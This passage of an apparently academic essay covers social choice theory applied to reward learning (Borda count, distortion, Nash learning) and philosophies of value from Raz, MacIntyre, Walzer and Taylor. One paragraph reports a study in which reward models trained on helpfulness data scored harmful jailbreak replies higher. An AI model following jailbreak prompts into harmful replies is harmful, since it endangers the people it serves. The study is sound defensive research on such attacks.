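Suppose we can measure well-being, and a life with well-being $w$ has utility $\sqrt{w}$. Compare a town where Ann and Bob each have 5 units of well-being with a town where Ann has 10 and Bob has none. Total well-being is 10 in both, but total utility is $2\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.47, in the equal town and $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, in the unequal one. Both of Harsanyi's rankings follow expected utility theory, and the collective ranking is a sum, yet it favours the worse-off in a way that utilitarianism doesn't. To get utilitarianism, we would have to add an assumption that few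 people find plausible, that a sure amount of well-being is as good for someone as a 50% chance of double that amount and a 50% chance of nothing.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that there may have been no precise quantity of well-being for Harsanyi to get wrong. If someone says one box is twice the size of another, she might mean its height or its volume. "Twice as much well-being" may be just as unclear, in which case Harsanyi could reasonably use gambles to make it precise. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to meet the objection differently, by assuming an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by total utility. They say their result deals with Sen's criticism but does not provide a foundation for utilitarianism.

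Greaves's reply is a good defence of Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism", but it makes his theorem less useful for deciding how much to favour the worse-off. If people's preferences between gambles define well-being, a system built on the theorem would have to take its attitude to inequality from people's attitudes to risk, and someone could think those are different matters.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected, on grounds of fairness, to the premise that the collective ranking follows expected utility theory. Suppose there is one spare concert ticket, and giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. If each outcome has a value of 1, tossing a coin for the ticket has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the premise makes the toss no better than handing the ticket to Ann. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance.

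A defender of the premise can save it by saying that losing a fair toss and being passed over are different outcomes for Bob, and that the second is worse. But if Bob only cares about getting the ticket, he has no preference between the two ways of losing it, so the defender has to rely on her own view that unfairness is bad for him.

The shared and split tosses raise a related worry about the Pareto condition. The shared toss always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while the split toss always leaves one of them with nothing. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition for uncertain prospects. The proof of the sum fails without that condition.

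### Reward learning as a Borda count

Engineers who train reward models use a voting method, usually without choosing one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward learning from people who disagree ranks options by Borda count.

They start from what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The rater's identity is the obvious case, since engineers usually pool comparisons anonymously. Another is the question the rater was answering, such as which reply is more helpful or which is less harmful. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people pick $a$ over $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is its average share across the $m$ options:

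$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

This ranks options in the same order as the points system above.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an option with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival. When the model fits the data as well as it can, each option's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. So the options with the most wins overall must have the highest rewards. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any option any reward.

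Suppose 55% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. With only A and B on offer, A leads by 55 to 45. Adding C gives these shares:

| | against A | against B | against C | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

B now has the highest total, so the reward model ranks it above A, even though no rater has changed her mind about A and B. If engineers sample the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The model then predicts that A has a 37% chance of beating B, although 55% of raters picked A over B.

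Someone looking for a broadly acceptable answer might well choose B, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. But B's win depends on C being among the options. In an election, the list of candidates is usually fixed before people vote, but a language model can produce a practically unlimited range of answers, and the ones raters see will change as the model changes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes this distinction between voting and training to Dai and Fleisig.

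Borda counting can also ignore how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10, showing it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

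Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that uses only such comparisons will, for some utilities, fail to rank options by their average utility. The learned ranking does match average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but that would require disagreement about the Pell Grant to look like disagreement about everything else. They also warn that giving full weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, since a few extreme people could then dominate.

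An experiment on real comparisons shows the effect of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

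Their remedy was to estimate a range of possible scores for each reply, with a wide range for replies that some raters liked and others condemned. In one version, this alone raised the figure slightly, to 32.1%. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range reduced it to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy at judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary pooled model. The improvement came from deciding to be cautious when raters disagree, which is sensible for dangerous requests but would be a poor way to judge unusual music.

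### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much utility can be lost when a method doesn't know how strongly people hold their preferences. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 4 means users could get, on average, a quarter of the satisfaction they might have had.

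The analysis assumes that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose between answers by the Boltzmann rule, with reliability $\beta$. It considers one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the losses don't come from a shortage of data.

If each user makes only one comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

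At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.53, so even the best method can end up with only 39% of the achievable average. The bound gets worse as users become more reliable, because how often they make mistakes indicates how strongly they prefer one answer to another. At $\beta = 5$, a user who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 picks the better one 73% of the time, while a user who values them at 1 and 0 does so 99% of the time. At $\beta = 50$ both pick it almost every time, so their choices look the same.

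Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use rewards. It chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. For the circle of 900 residents, it would choose music, film and football with probability one third each. In the example with A, B and C, it would choose A every time, because A beats both B and C by 55 to 45.

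They also take account of a common restriction in training. Developers usually stop a model from moving too far from its original behaviour, to avoid damaging it. For large $\beta$, the bounds are roughly as follows:

| Method | No restriction | Must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | at least exponential in $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
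| Best possible with one comparison per user | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |

With the restriction, RLHF's distortion has no limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that deployed chatbots come close to them. The comparison also takes average utility as the goal and measures everyone's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, which settles how to compare people before any training starts. Within those limits, the result is a strong reason to prefer Nash learning, because no other method has a better worst case.

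### Other results on alignment as social choice

Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should inform how developers use human feedback. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) lists it among several papers that take this view. These papers argue for asking which conditions a training method should meet, but they don't prove that a particular method meets them.

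Ge and colleagues (2024) studied that question for models that can't give every answer an independent reward. In their setting, called linear social choice, a fixed list of numerical features describes each answer, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Two answers with the same features must get the same reward, even if people feel differently about them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites their work as evidence that standard reward learning can fail desirable conditions of fairness and consistency. Ge and colleagues adapted a different voting rule to this setting so that it guarantees the conditions they wanted.

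*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is a case of linear social choice whenever utilities have this linear form. The paper assumes that people have already reported their preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them, and examines which methods give people no reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one person drawn at random decides. That person can't gain by lying about what she wants, but everyone else's preferences have no effect on the decision.

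*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if exactly one person labels each pair. An option that beats every other then has a perfect record, so the Borda count can't rank it below anything. But the paper also reports a result from Liu and colleagues that circular majorities become almost certain as the number of raters grows. That result depends on a general model of how people's preferences vary. If everyone's preferences were single-peaked, as with closing times, majorities among an odd number of raters would never be circular.

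### Who chooses the rule?

When 55% of raters rank A first and 45% rank B first, RLHF selects B and Nash learning selects A from the same comparisons. A developer who prefers one result needs a reason, such as respect for majorities or concern for people who would get their last choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* concludes that every objective for learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer had one in mind.

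People could vote on the rule, but someone must decide how to count that vote. Asking them to agree on written principles for an AI has a similar problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that such a document is itself a product of aggregation, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which even unlimited information about rankings would not be enough. Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor. Paul wants some of Peter's money, and Peter wants to keep it. If their fortunes were swapped but their preferences stayed the same, the same transfer would take from the poor man to give to the rich one. A rule based only on who prefers what must treat both transfers alike. A rule that favours only the transfer to the poor man must also depend on how much each man has, and someone has to decide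 that this matters.

Preferences alone don't determine how they should be combined. This is a problem for the view that an AI's objective can come entirely from what people want, but it doesn't support the rival view that value belongs to particular groups. Circles and reversals arise from combining conflicting preferences, whatever those preferences are about. Three friends choosing a pizza can produce a circular majority, but that doesn't show that the value of a topping depends on a shared practice.

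Aggregation can still be useful despite these theorems. Majority voting between two options meets all of Arrow's conditions, and when almost everyone agrees, most reasonable rules give the same answer. Some rules are also plainly better than others for a given purpose. For example, a town that wants high average satisfaction has good reason to avoid a method that can choose an option with only a tiny fraction of the average satisfaction another option would give.

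Arrow and Harsanyi both assume a fixed set of options and people who can rank them all. The 950 residents who have never heard the music can't do that, and neither can someone who finds two options incomparable.

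## Arguments that values depend on shared practices

Arrow and Harsanyi start with options that people can already rank. They don't ask how a town came to have a new kind of music to vote on, or what makes one performance of it better than another. Raz addresses those questions in *The Practice of Value*, three lectures he gave at Berkeley in March 2001. He argues that many values exist only because groups of people once behaved in certain ways, but that they are values for everyone, including people who have never heard of the group.

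### The special and general theses

Raz's special thesis is that "some values exist only if there are (or were) social practices sustaining them". He applies it to the arts, leisure pursuits, personal relationships such as friendship, and institutions such as the state.

The general thesis is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on social practices, either because the special thesis applies to them or because they depend on values to which it applies. Justice depends on practices mostly in the second way. People can suffer injustice in a society that has no practice of justice, but justice matters largely because it lets people pursue worthwhile things, such as a profession or a marriage, and many of these exist only through practices.

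A group has a sustaining practice for a value if its members behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and do so because they openly believe that what they are doing is worthwhile. They don't have to understand the value correctly. Suppose the fifty players in the town thought that completing a broken phrase brought good luck. They might still rehearse, listen closely and reject clumsy completions, and they would think all this worth doing. Their conduct could then sustain the musical value even though they had mistaken it for something else. Making the same sounds purely by accident could not sustain it.

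Raz keeps the definition loose partly to avoid having to say how well people must understand a value before they can sustain it. Under this loose definition, people can also sustain a general value through more specific ones. For example, a country can respect freedom by upholding the rule of law, even if its people lack a general concept of freedom. A looser link between practice and value also leaves people room to reinterpret the value later.

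### Why a value outlives its practice

The special thesis includes the words "are (or were)" because a value needs a practice only to come into existence. Greek tragedy and its forms of excellence grew out of practices that disappeared long ago, but a modern reader can still see that one tragedy is better than another. People can learn about such a value from records, or forget it and rediscover it. If the fifty players gave up their music but left recordings and notes, a resident who found these a century later could learn what a good completion was.

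Once a value exists, it "bears on everything, without restriction", but this doesn't oblige the other 950 residents to attend. In a review of another of Raz's books, *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Harcourt (2002) describes its distinction between respecting what is valuable, which everyone must do, and engaging with it, which is optional. The 950 may therefore watch films every Thursday instead, as long as they don't damage the instruments.

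On Raz's view, a practice affects whether a value exists but doesn't limit where it applies. This separates his position from radical relativism, the view that every standard of value is valid only where people practise it or under some similar social condition. If the radical relativists' claim holds everywhere, at least one standard isn't relative, and if it holds only in some societies, standards elsewhere may not be relative.

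### What practices cannot do

A practice can also sustain bad things. The practices that make friendship possible also make betrayal possible. Raz thinks that we can tell whether a practice sustains something good only by arguing about it, using all the concepts and information available, and that its participants have no special authority in this argument.

He also lists four classes of value that the special thesis doesn't cover:

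- Pure sensory pleasure, such as the pleasure of a taste.
- The beauty of nature.
- Many enabling values, which make it possible to pursue other values. Freedom is one, since people can be free without anybody realising it.
- The value of people, and of any other beings that can value things.

The last of these is the most important for politics. If a society holds slaves and has no practice of respecting them, the slaves are still just as valuable, and the society is wrong about their value.

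Even so, Raz thinks that the values that can give a life meaning all depend on practices, directly or indirectly. Being a teacher or a doctor can make a life meaningful, but merely not being a murderer can't. He says sensory pleasures and the enjoyment of nature can't either, unless they become part of something cultural. Someone might object that a hermit could build a life around watching birds. Raz could answer that birdwatching is itself a cultural pursuit, though a hermit who had invented it for himself would be harder to explain.

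These arguments don't support the idea that people can define value at will. The fifty players couldn't make a sneeze an excellent completion just by announcing that it was one. They would have to show what it added to the music.

### Judging something by its kind

Someone who respects many cultures seems to risk contradicting herself, because she will praise things in one culture that she would criticise in another. Raz answers that she can judge each thing by the standards of its kind, as the critic in his example does with Byzantine and Gothic churches.

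"Heavy walls make a church better" and "heavy walls make a church worse" contradict each other if they are about churches in general, but not if one applies the Byzantine standard and the other the Gothic. The critic calls both buildings good without limiting that judgment to their kind, but her reasons for it depend on the kind.

She can't tell from her verdicts which church is better. Raz says that works of different kinds are often incommensurable in value, so two buildings can both be excellent even if neither is better and they aren't equal. He thinks the same can be true of legal systems. Some of what makes an adversarial system of criminal justice good would be a fault in a prosecutorial system, but neither system has to be worse.

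People routinely judge things by the standards of their kind, usually without noticing. When someone asks "Was it a good party?" or "Is this a good apple?", the listener knows from the noun which standard to use. Raz rejects the sceptical view that only general qualities matter. A romantic comedy and a domestic drama could both be witty, well plotted and generous about people. The romantic comedy differs in how it combines these qualities, and the standard for combining them well is a value of its own. The economist Kelvin Lancaster's view that new goods are bundles of old attributes leaves out this further standard.

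A critic can judge a work this way even if it doesn't belong to a kind. Raz's example is *In Cold Blood*, Truman Capote's account of a murder case, which Raz says is neither a novel nor a documentary. A critic can compare it with both. If Capote gives a conversation that no witness recorded, that is a fault in reporting but normal in a novel. The critic then asks whether the departure was arbitrary or sensible, and whether the book is better for it. There are also standards for how well a work parodies a kind, defies it, or seems to belong to one kind at one moment and a different kind at the next.

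### How new kinds arise

According to Raz, the novel became a distinct kind, with its own standard, when a practice of writing, reading and judging novels developed. A different practice would have produced a different kind of book and a different standard. The standard also kept changing, so readers judged a mid-Victorian novel somewhat differently from an early Victorian one. Opera came out of earlier social forms in a similar way. Its standard requires words and music to enrich each other but leaves open how, so composers and critics have much to disagree about.

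In his third lecture he describes two ways a kind can gradually change. In one, people like a variation and it catches on. For example, a player might start completing phrases in a different key, and twenty years later listeners might expect it.

The other way begins with a disagreement that the practice can't settle. All fifty players agree that a completion should be surprising and should also sound right, but they disagree about which matters more. Both views fit everything the players agree on, and neither is better supported. Raz thinks that in such a case both sides can be correct, just as two pianists can give very different but equally good interpretations of a Schubert sonata. If the teachers who favour surprise happen to attract more pupils, the next generation may take it for granted that surprise matters more, which would answer a question the old standard left open.

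Not every disagreement is like this. Raz says we know that Tolstoy is a better novelist than Elizabeth Gaskell, and that many interpretations are simply wrong.

He is cautious about deliberate revolutions. People often give up familiar values for a vision of something better, but the vision rarely comes true as they intended. A new form of good becomes definite enough to pursue on purpose only after many repeated actions and interactions, and by then it usually differs from the original plan. For example, someone who invents a new kind of music can't decide by herself what its standard will be.

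### What this means for metrics

Raz's lectures help explain how a good metric can fail, although they are not about measurement. Suppose a concert society scores recordings by averaging two marks out of ten, one for clean tone and one for continuous melody. The average matches expert opinion well for all the music its members know. A conventional duet gets 8 for tone and 9 for continuity, averaging 8.5. One of the first broken-phrase duets gets 8 for tone and 2 for continuity, averaging 5. If the players smooth over the break, continuity rises to 8 and so does the average. A pair who followed the metric would remove the break, which might have become the centre of a new form.

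Testing the metric on more of the old recordings wouldn't reveal this problem, because continuity is a merit in the old kinds. To find it, the society would have to notice that the duet might not be a failed example of an old kind.

On Raz's view, the standard for the fifty's music doesn't exist on the first evening, because they have no settled practice yet. It is therefore hard to say what makes the score of 5 a mistake. A critic could still compare the duet with existing kinds of music, as she would compare *In Cold Blood* with novels and reporting, and ask whether the break improves it. She could also appeal to a general value such as beauty, since Raz says people can realise general values in ways that nobody yet knows. And if a value applies to everything once it exists, it presumably applies to old recordings too, so the first duet could turn out to have been good by a standard that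 nobody could have used at the time.

Most things that score badly and resemble nothing else are just bad, so the society can't solve its problem by rewarding oddity. It may have to keep some odd recordings and wait to see whether people develop a practice around them.

Once they have, the society could collect the players' judgements and fit a new metric to them. Raz gives two reasons to expect difficulties. The first is that much evaluative knowledge is implicit. In his example, John knows the bus timetable perfectly and can state a complete procedure for choosing a bus. Jane, a good judge of wine, may be able to explain every aspect of any one choice, but she can't give a procedure that covers all her choices. This is a strong objection to a written list of rules but a weaker one to a program trained on examples, because the program doesn't need Jane to put her knowledge into words.

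The other reason does apply to such a program. Raz argues that we can't describe a practice in value-free terms and then infer from that description the value the practice sustains. Even if a value-free description covered every good completion so far, it wouldn't explain why they belong together, so we couldn't use it to decide which new ones to include if circumstances were very different. This is a philosophical claim about concepts, and Raz offers no experiment to support it. If a program learned from old examples and kept agreeing with thoughtful critics about new kinds of work, that would be evidence that the claim matters less in practice than he suggests.

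### Do practices only give access to values?

The most serious objection to the special thesis is that practices may only help people appreciate values that already existed. Operatic excellence could be like the beauty of a sunset, and the history of opera would then be the history of how people came to notice it.

Raz's first argument for social dependence starts from the idea that values need valuers. A good fruit that nobody eats and a good novel that nobody will ever read have value, but their value goes unfulfilled. So there seems to be no point in values existing if nobody can appreciate them. Raz admits that this doesn't prove his thesis, since something can be pointless and still exist.

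His main argument is about what kinds are:

1. Opera came into existence in a particular period, through social practices.
2. Part of understanding what opera is consists in understanding what makes an opera good. The standard helps to make opera the kind of thing it is.
3. So the practices that created opera also created its standard of excellence.

The first two steps are plausible, but someone who believes that people discovered operatic excellence can reject the third. People invented the rules of chess, and the concept of checkmate depends on them. Yet it was presumably always true that in any game with those rules, a king and rook could force checkmate against a lone king. It may likewise always have been true that works combining words and music in a certain way would be excellent. Raz could accept this and say that a truth about what would be excellent is not yet a value. The two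 sides would then disagree much less than they first seemed to, and partly about how to use the word "value".

Raz also relies on the premise that a value exists only if it is possible for something to have it. This premise supports his argument only if "possible" means possible under the practices of the time. Nobody could have written a good opera with the practices of 1400. But people in 1400 could have developed different practices, so in a looser sense a good opera was already possible. If the looser sense is the right one, operatic excellence existed in 1400, but people had no access to it.

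The stricter sense of "possible" makes it harder to defend Raz's claim that values are universal because in principle they can occur at any time and place. Harcourt discusses English-language films in the style of Bollywood, the Hindi film industry. Some of their merits seem to depend on a mixture of cultures that didn't exist until recently. In *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Raz answered this kind of objection by saying that the necessary social conditions could have come about at any time. Harcourt points out that even if those conditions could always have come about, there were times when they hadn't, and the films weren't possible then. So Raz seems to need the strict sense of "possible" to show that practices create values and the loose sense to show that those values are universal.

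Harcourt suggests that Raz can give up the second claim without losing much. A merit can make a film better wherever it occurs, even if it couldn't have occurred in every century. That is enough to reject the view that a quality might be a merit in one case and not in another, and it lets Raz keep the stricter sense of "possible".

The case that people need shared practices to appreciate some values is much stronger than the case that those values depend on practices to exist. Nearly everyone can agree that people need a practice to appreciate opera, and Raz calls this relatively uncontroversial. He describes the further idea, that the standard for an art form emerges along with it, as obscure but almost compelling. His argument makes this idea attractive but doesn't rule out the possibility that the standard already existed and people discovered it.

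The difference would matter if someone built a machine to judge the town's music. When the players disagree about surprise and the practice doesn't settle the question, people who think value is discovered can say that one side may be right and that a better observer could find out which. On Raz's view, there is nothing more to find out. A single ranking from the machine would reflect a choice of one acceptable interpretation over another, and its designers shouldn't present that choice as a measurement.

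### Objections from Korsgaard, Pippin and Williams

Raz published the lectures as a book in 2003, with comments by three other philosophers. The most fundamental challenge comes from Korsgaard (2003), who argues in *The Dependence of Value on Humanity* that humanity is the ultimate source of value. She draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that the basic characteristic of humanity is the power to set ends, or choose what to pursue.

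The reasoning behind this rests on a reading of Kant that Korsgaard re-examined in *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021). On this reading, we treat whatever we choose as valuable only on the condition that our power of rational choice is valuable, so that power must have value unconditionally. A player who gives her evenings to the music treats it as worth pursuing, and so treats herself as someone whose choices matter. The practice gives her something to choose, but the value of what she chooses depends on her.

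Raz and Korsgaard agree that people's own value doesn't come from a practice, but they differ over whether everything else gets its value from people. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, a later work, Korsgaard (2025) holds that whatever is good must be good for someone, because goodness is a relation and not a property. Raz would say that an excellent novel nobody will ever read is good but its value is unfulfilled, whereas on Korsgaard's view the novel is good only if it stands in the right relation to someone.

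Her account better explains why value should matter to us at all, but it helps less with the question the fifty players argue about. Two players may choose the same end with equal commitment, yet one may be much better at completing a phrase. To explain that difference, we need something like a standard for the kind of music they play.

Robert Pippin examined social dependence in an ironic form, and Bernard Williams agreed with his arguments. Irony might be a problem because a player who accepts Raz's theory believes that her standard of a good completion could easily have been different. She may then find it hard to keep defending that standard in earnest.

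Raz's lectures suggest a reply. When she defends a completion, her reason is that the second player's phrase answered the first one's rhythm, not that the players have a certain practice. Learning the history of the practice doesn't make that reason worse. Raz accepts that there is contingency "at the heart of value" and that any fixed standard is temporary and fragile. His view can explain why her reasons may still be good, but it can't guarantee that she will go on caring about them.

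In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams had already argued for a "relativism of distance", which conflicts with Raz's claim that values apply without restriction. Nobody today could really live as a medieval samurai, so he thought there was little point in judging that whole way of life good or bad. This is more convincing about ways of life than about art, since we can read ancient Athenian tragedies and find some better than others even though we can't become ancient Athenians.

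In his response, Raz called the three comments "hard-hitting" and described the lectures as little more than a first attempt at the subject. He clarified obscure parts of the lectures and contrasted his position with his critics' instead of answering them point by point. He discussed method and ontology, relativism, how genres relate to value and normativity, and finally pluralism and liberal values.

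### MacIntyre's internal goods

Other philosophers have based accounts of value on shared activities without adopting Raz's theses. Charles Taylor's claim that some goods are irreducibly social is mainly about whether such goods can be added up. Alasdair MacIntyre is closer to Raz because he asks how an activity comes to have its own standards.

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre describes a child who doesn't want to learn chess. An adult offers her sweets for playing and more sweets for winning. As long as she plays only for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. In time she may come to care about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess involves, and if she cheats then, she defeats only herself.

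The sweets are an external good, which she could have got in many other ways. The particular skill and imagination are goods internal to chess, and she can get them only by playing chess or a very similar game. MacIntyre adds that people who lack experience of a practice can't competently judge its internal goods. He also thinks practices need institutions, such as chess clubs, but these have to deal in external goods like money and status, so they can corrupt the practice.

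The distinction clearly explains what goes wrong if the town rewards its players for listening hours. The hours are an external good, and players who care only about them have no reason to avoid a catchy refrain. Raz gives outsiders a larger role in judging a practice than MacIntyre does, but he too thinks that someone with no grasp of the relevant concepts can't take part in the argument.

A strong objection is that a practice can have demanding standards and still be cruel. A guild of torturers might teach its apprentices patience and skill, and its members might take pride in work that only they could fully assess. Excellence by the guild's standards would not show that torture was worth doing. MacIntyre accepts that there may be evil practices, and says we must also consider the place of a practice in a whole human life and in a moral tradition. This answer is reasonable, but it means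 that people can't judge whether to continue a practice from its internal goods alone.

### Walzer's social meanings

Michael Walzer gives a society's shared understandings more authority than Raz or MacIntyre does. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that goods have no single meaning across societies. Bread can be food, the body of Christ or a sign of hospitality. He holds that a good's meaning in a society determines how its members should distribute it. If they understand medical care as something for the sick, they should distribute it by illness rather than wealth.

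On Walzer's account, the residents in the dispute over the hall would first ask what the hall means to them. If they all think of it as a place for people to make things together, the players have a good claim to Thursday evenings even though they are outnumbered. If they think of it as a business that pays for the school roof, the supporters of the film night have a better claim. They would not need to count preferences in either case.

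But a society's shared understandings can be unjust. In a strict caste society, people may understand education or clean water as goods that belong to the higher castes. If justice means following shared understandings, those who refuse water to a low-caste family seem to be acting justly. Raz can say that they are wrong, because he holds that a person's value doesn't depend on any practice.

Walzer accepts that a society of this kind could be just by its own standards if its members really shared the understandings behind it. He adds that they may not, and that if the people at the bottom are angry, their view of what the goods mean counts too. This qualification is important, but it helps only where people have been able to form and express a complaint. A family that has never heard anyone question the rule about water may sincerely accept it even though it leaves them thirsty.

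## Arguments that some goods cannot be added up

Walzer's residents can decide who gets the hall by asking what the hall is for, but a town council with one budget for music, films and a clinic has a harder job. Economists would usually advise the council to work out what each resident gains from each option and add up the gains. Charles Taylor argues that this method leaves something out, because the worth of a culture is more than the sum of what individuals get from it. Other philosophers argue that certain goods have no common scale, so even one person choosing for herself could not add up their value.

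### Taylor on dams and languages

In his 1990 essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", Taylor argues against the welfarism that utilitarians usually accept. Helfer and Camati (2019), in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*, explain that welfarism assumes that an action's value depends on its consequences, that consequences matter only for the satisfaction they bring, and that only individuals can be satisfied. Taylor sums up the resulting view as "all goods are in the last analysis the goods of individuals".

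He concedes that this is true of dams and national defence. A dam protects everyone who lives along a stream, even if nobody knows exactly who they all are. But it is good only because it protects particular people from flooding, so adding up the benefit to each household counts all of its value.

Charles Taylor argues that languages and cultures differ from goods that can be added up because they give individual acts their meaning. *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social* (Vuille, 2013) illustrates this with a man who raises his right hand and waves it. He could do that alone on a desert island, but to greet someone by waving, he needs a society in which the gesture counts as a greeting.

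Taylor's example is that a Neolithic farmer could not have called anyone sophisticated. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, quotes Taylor's contrast with building a pyramid. A Neolithic village couldn't build a pyramid either, but only because it had too few workers, and we can imagine ways around that shortage. Calling someone sophisticated requires a language in which people already sort each other in that way, so more workers would not have helped.

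Taylor borrows a distinction from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure between *parole*, an individual act of speech, and *langue*, the system of a language. Every act of speech relies on the langue, which survives and changes only through such acts. One speaker can coin a word but can't make it part of the language alone. The langue also isn't the sum of everything people have said, because a record of every sentence would include mistakes, which are mistakes only by the standard of the langue. In the town, each completion of a broken phrase is like an act of speech, and the players' standard is like the langue.

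Taylor's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People value things such as frankness between equals, authentic self-expression and certain experiences of art.
2. These can be good in the way they are only against a background of shared understanding. In medieval Japan, Taylor says, people might have found frankness between equals incomprehensible or wrong.
3. The background belongs to the society as a whole, as a langue does.
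4. If the things it makes possible are good, then, other things being equal, the culture is good too.
5. The culture isn't good merely as a means, because nothing else could have produced the same goods.
6. So there is a good that is not a sum of benefits to individuals, and welfarism is false.

A culture differs most from a dam at the fifth step. Taylor imagines a rich man who surrounds his property with a force field that keeps out water, so he gets the whole benefit of a dam while his neighbours are flooded. Nobody could get the benefit of a culture privately in this way. Rothfork, in notes on *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, adds that people learn what physics or music has to offer only by devoting years to it, and that those years change them. They can't first specify the benefit and then look for the easiest way to get it.

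Friendship is Taylor's second kind of irreducibly social good. Two people who happen to enjoy the same film each have a good of their own, but a friendship is good partly because both friends understand it to be good. If one of them stops valuing it in the same way, the friendship is in danger.

### Which step the critics attack

Vuille thinks the fifth step fails because a thing can be indispensable to what we value and still be valuable only for what it makes possible. Nobody could have coffee, films or music without matter, and matter has no substitute, but a person who enjoys coffee doesn't value matter for its own sake.

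Taylor has a partial answer. A listener who admires a good completion admires it as a completion, so the players' standard is part of what she values, whereas a coffee drinker doesn't value the coffee's chemistry. This answer works for the standard of a particular practice, but it doesn't obviously extend to a whole culture, which also makes many bad things possible. If a society's ideas of honour allow for both heroism and feuds, we have reasons both for and against valuing those ideas.

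The political theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects the conclusion more directly. He argues that anything valuable must be valuable to someone and that groups have no interests apart from those of their members, so a good for a group is always a set of goods for individuals. Keba, who also defends individualism, thinks this objection misses Taylor's point. Taylor claims that people can enjoy some goods only together, and that nobody can understand the value of these goods by studying each person in isolation. He doesn't claim that groups are subjects with interests of their own.

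In his own reply, Keba disputes the step from the irreducibility of culture to the claim that culture is a good which politics should protect. He doesn't dispute the irreducibility itself. He reads Taylor as arguing that culture is valuable because agency is valuable and people can't be agents without a culture. But culture in turn depends on brute facts. Some cultures treat death as a release and others as a defeat, and both are interpretations of the biological fact that life ends. That fact limits the possible interpretations, since no culture could think of death as salty. If culture is valuable because it is a condition of agency, then such facts are valuable for at least as good a reason, and Taylor has no reason to stop at culture. Nor could anyone base a policy on valuing every condition of choice. For example, the fact that people die doesn't help to decide whether Quebec should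 have the cultural autonomy Taylor wanted for it.

Taylor might respond that politics deals with conditions people can destroy. A government can let a language die out but can't abolish mortality. This seems right, but people can also destroy other conditions they depend on, such as clean water, so a government would still have to weigh culture against these. The argument from agency also supports only the claim that people need some culture, not that they need to keep a particular one. A Quebec family that switched from French to English would still be able to choose and act. To explain what the family has lost, Taylor needs to say what was good about French-speaking life in particular, and his first step does this better than a general argument about agency.

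Keba concedes that he has not proved individualism. He claims only that this well-known objection to it is inconclusive.

### Existing only in a group and being good only as a whole

Taylor's examples combine dependence on a group with value that can't be divided into parts, but we should keep these two properties apart. A football match exists only if a group plays it, but its value could consist entirely of what each player and spectator gets out of it. A hermit's poem may be good only as a whole, with no line worth much by itself, even though no group helped create it.

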